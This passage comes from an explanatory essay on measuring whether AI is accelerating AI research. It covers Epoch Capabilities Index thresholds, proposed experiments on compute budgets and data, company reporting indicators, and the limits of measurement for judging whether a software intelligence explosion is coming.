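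That jump may have come from a larger model. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that if size explains the jump, progress could slow again as computing power returns to its trend. METR's November report attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but METR had access to internal data that outsiders couldn't use to check the trend.

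With enough data, it should be possible to tell apart the causes of faster progress. If a company only trains larger models, capability rises faster but efficiency at fixed computing power doesn't improve any faster. If it hires more researchers, efficiency improves faster, roughly in line with the number of staff. If AI is speeding up the research, efficiency improves faster than the growth in staff and experiment chips can explain. All of these usually happen together, so separating them requires good records of each.

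Even an acceleration caused by AI can fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as cheap. The total cost falls only by about half, from 100 to 50.5, and further improvements to that step would save almost nothing. While the cost was falling, however, the company would have seen rapid progress caused by AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know which algorithms AI is improving, as well as how much it helps overall.

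### A threshold for AI's contribution

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

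They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r, the return to research, equal to 1. Each additional point then has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point has probably been less than 15%. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. Even if AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in spring 2026, that is a gain of only about 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate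 the effect of the newest models.

The comparison depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's finding that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion.

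### Experiments that would separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from past research, think that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same historical data. They propose several:

- **Algorithms against data.** Researchers would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.
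- **Random computing budgets.** A company would give some researchers more computing power than others, at random, and compare how much they discover. This would isolate the effect of computing power from the tendency of the best researchers to get the most chips.
- **Small runs against large ones.** Researchers would test whether improvements found in small models still work in much larger ones. If they usually do, limited computing power is a weaker obstacle.

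The experiment on computing budgets could change the forecast most. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If labour can partly replace computing power, as a σ of 1 implies, automating the labour has only a third of the effect that r suggests. That would reduce their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to well below 1.

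Hans Gundlach and colleagues have done part of the third experiment by testing older and newer designs at several sizes, but their largest models were far smaller than leading ones. Nobody seems to have published the random-budget experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues were still requesting in September 2026. On data, they cite arguments on both sides but no controlled experiment.

They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to make the budget experiment cheaper. Agents would also make it easier to test σ, which makes a clear difference only when labour grows a great deal, because a company could more easily give a team 100 times as many agents than 100 times as many people. If labour and computing power matter equally, that increase would make research about twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and ten times as fast if σ is 1. The result would apply to human researchers only if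 agents use experiments in a similar way, although agents matter more for a takeoff.

Ho and Whitfill admit that experiments wouldn't answer every question. Testing an improvement at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford. One critic of the proposal would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning from a few examples. That would help predict when research will be automated, but it wouldn't show how quickly progress would continue afterwards.

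### What companies could report

Much of the missing evidence exists only inside AI companies. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators, because existing rules either don't cover AI research inside companies adequately or don't specify what to report. Their indicators have three purposes:

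| Purpose | What companies would report | Main use in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely | How far chips, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress; how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers | Takeoff speed |
| Noticing when one begins | The share of research contributions that AI produces; how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient | Dates, and takeoff speed once the loop has started |
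| Keeping AI under control | Where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, who supervises it, and incidents involving internal systems | Little; these concern how dangerous a takeoff would be |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe 14 measures in more detail in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They think companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power and what share of research spending goes to computing power. Tracking how researchers spend their time would take more work and raise privacy concerns. They suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published.

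None of these numbers is reliable alone. A company that replaced staff with AI would spend a larger share of its research budget on computing power, but so would one that kept its staff and ran bigger experiments. Knowing what share of the computing power runs AI systems that do research would help distinguish the two. If that share rose while the number of human researchers fell and efficiency improved faster, the case that AI was driving progress would be much stronger.

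### What measurements cannot settle

Even complete reporting wouldn't show whether growth was singular. As Toby Ord explains in a Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, the answer depends on the whole future path of capability, and measurements cover only a finite part of it. Confirming or ruling out singular growth therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the rest of the curve.

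Suppose the capability of a company's AI has grown a thousandfold, and its growth rate has doubled every time capability doubled. If this pattern continued indefinitely, capability would reach infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate instead stopped rising tomorrow, capability would grow exponentially and always remain finite. Both futures fit every measurement so far. Years of steady exponential growth can't rule out a singularity either, because the growth rate could start to rise later.

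Ord still treats local measurements as limited evidence. Singular growth is more likely if a 1% increase in capability has been raising the absolute rate of progress by more than 1%, and less likely if the rise has been smaller. It also helps to know whether that effect is getting stronger or weaker, and how far generation times could fall. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

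Measurement error matters most near the threshold. An estimate of r = 1.05, give or take 0.3, provides almost no evidence about whether progress will accelerate. An estimate of 2 with the same error would be strong evidence that it will, at least for a while.

People preparing for a takeoff mostly need to know what will happen over the next few doublings, and a local measurement can be enough for that. If the values that Chan and colleagues used held for two doublings of software quality after full automation, and r then fell to exactly 1, progress would stop accelerating but stay about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. Their tenfold increase in pace needs several more doublings, so it depends much more on the part of the curve that nobody has measured.
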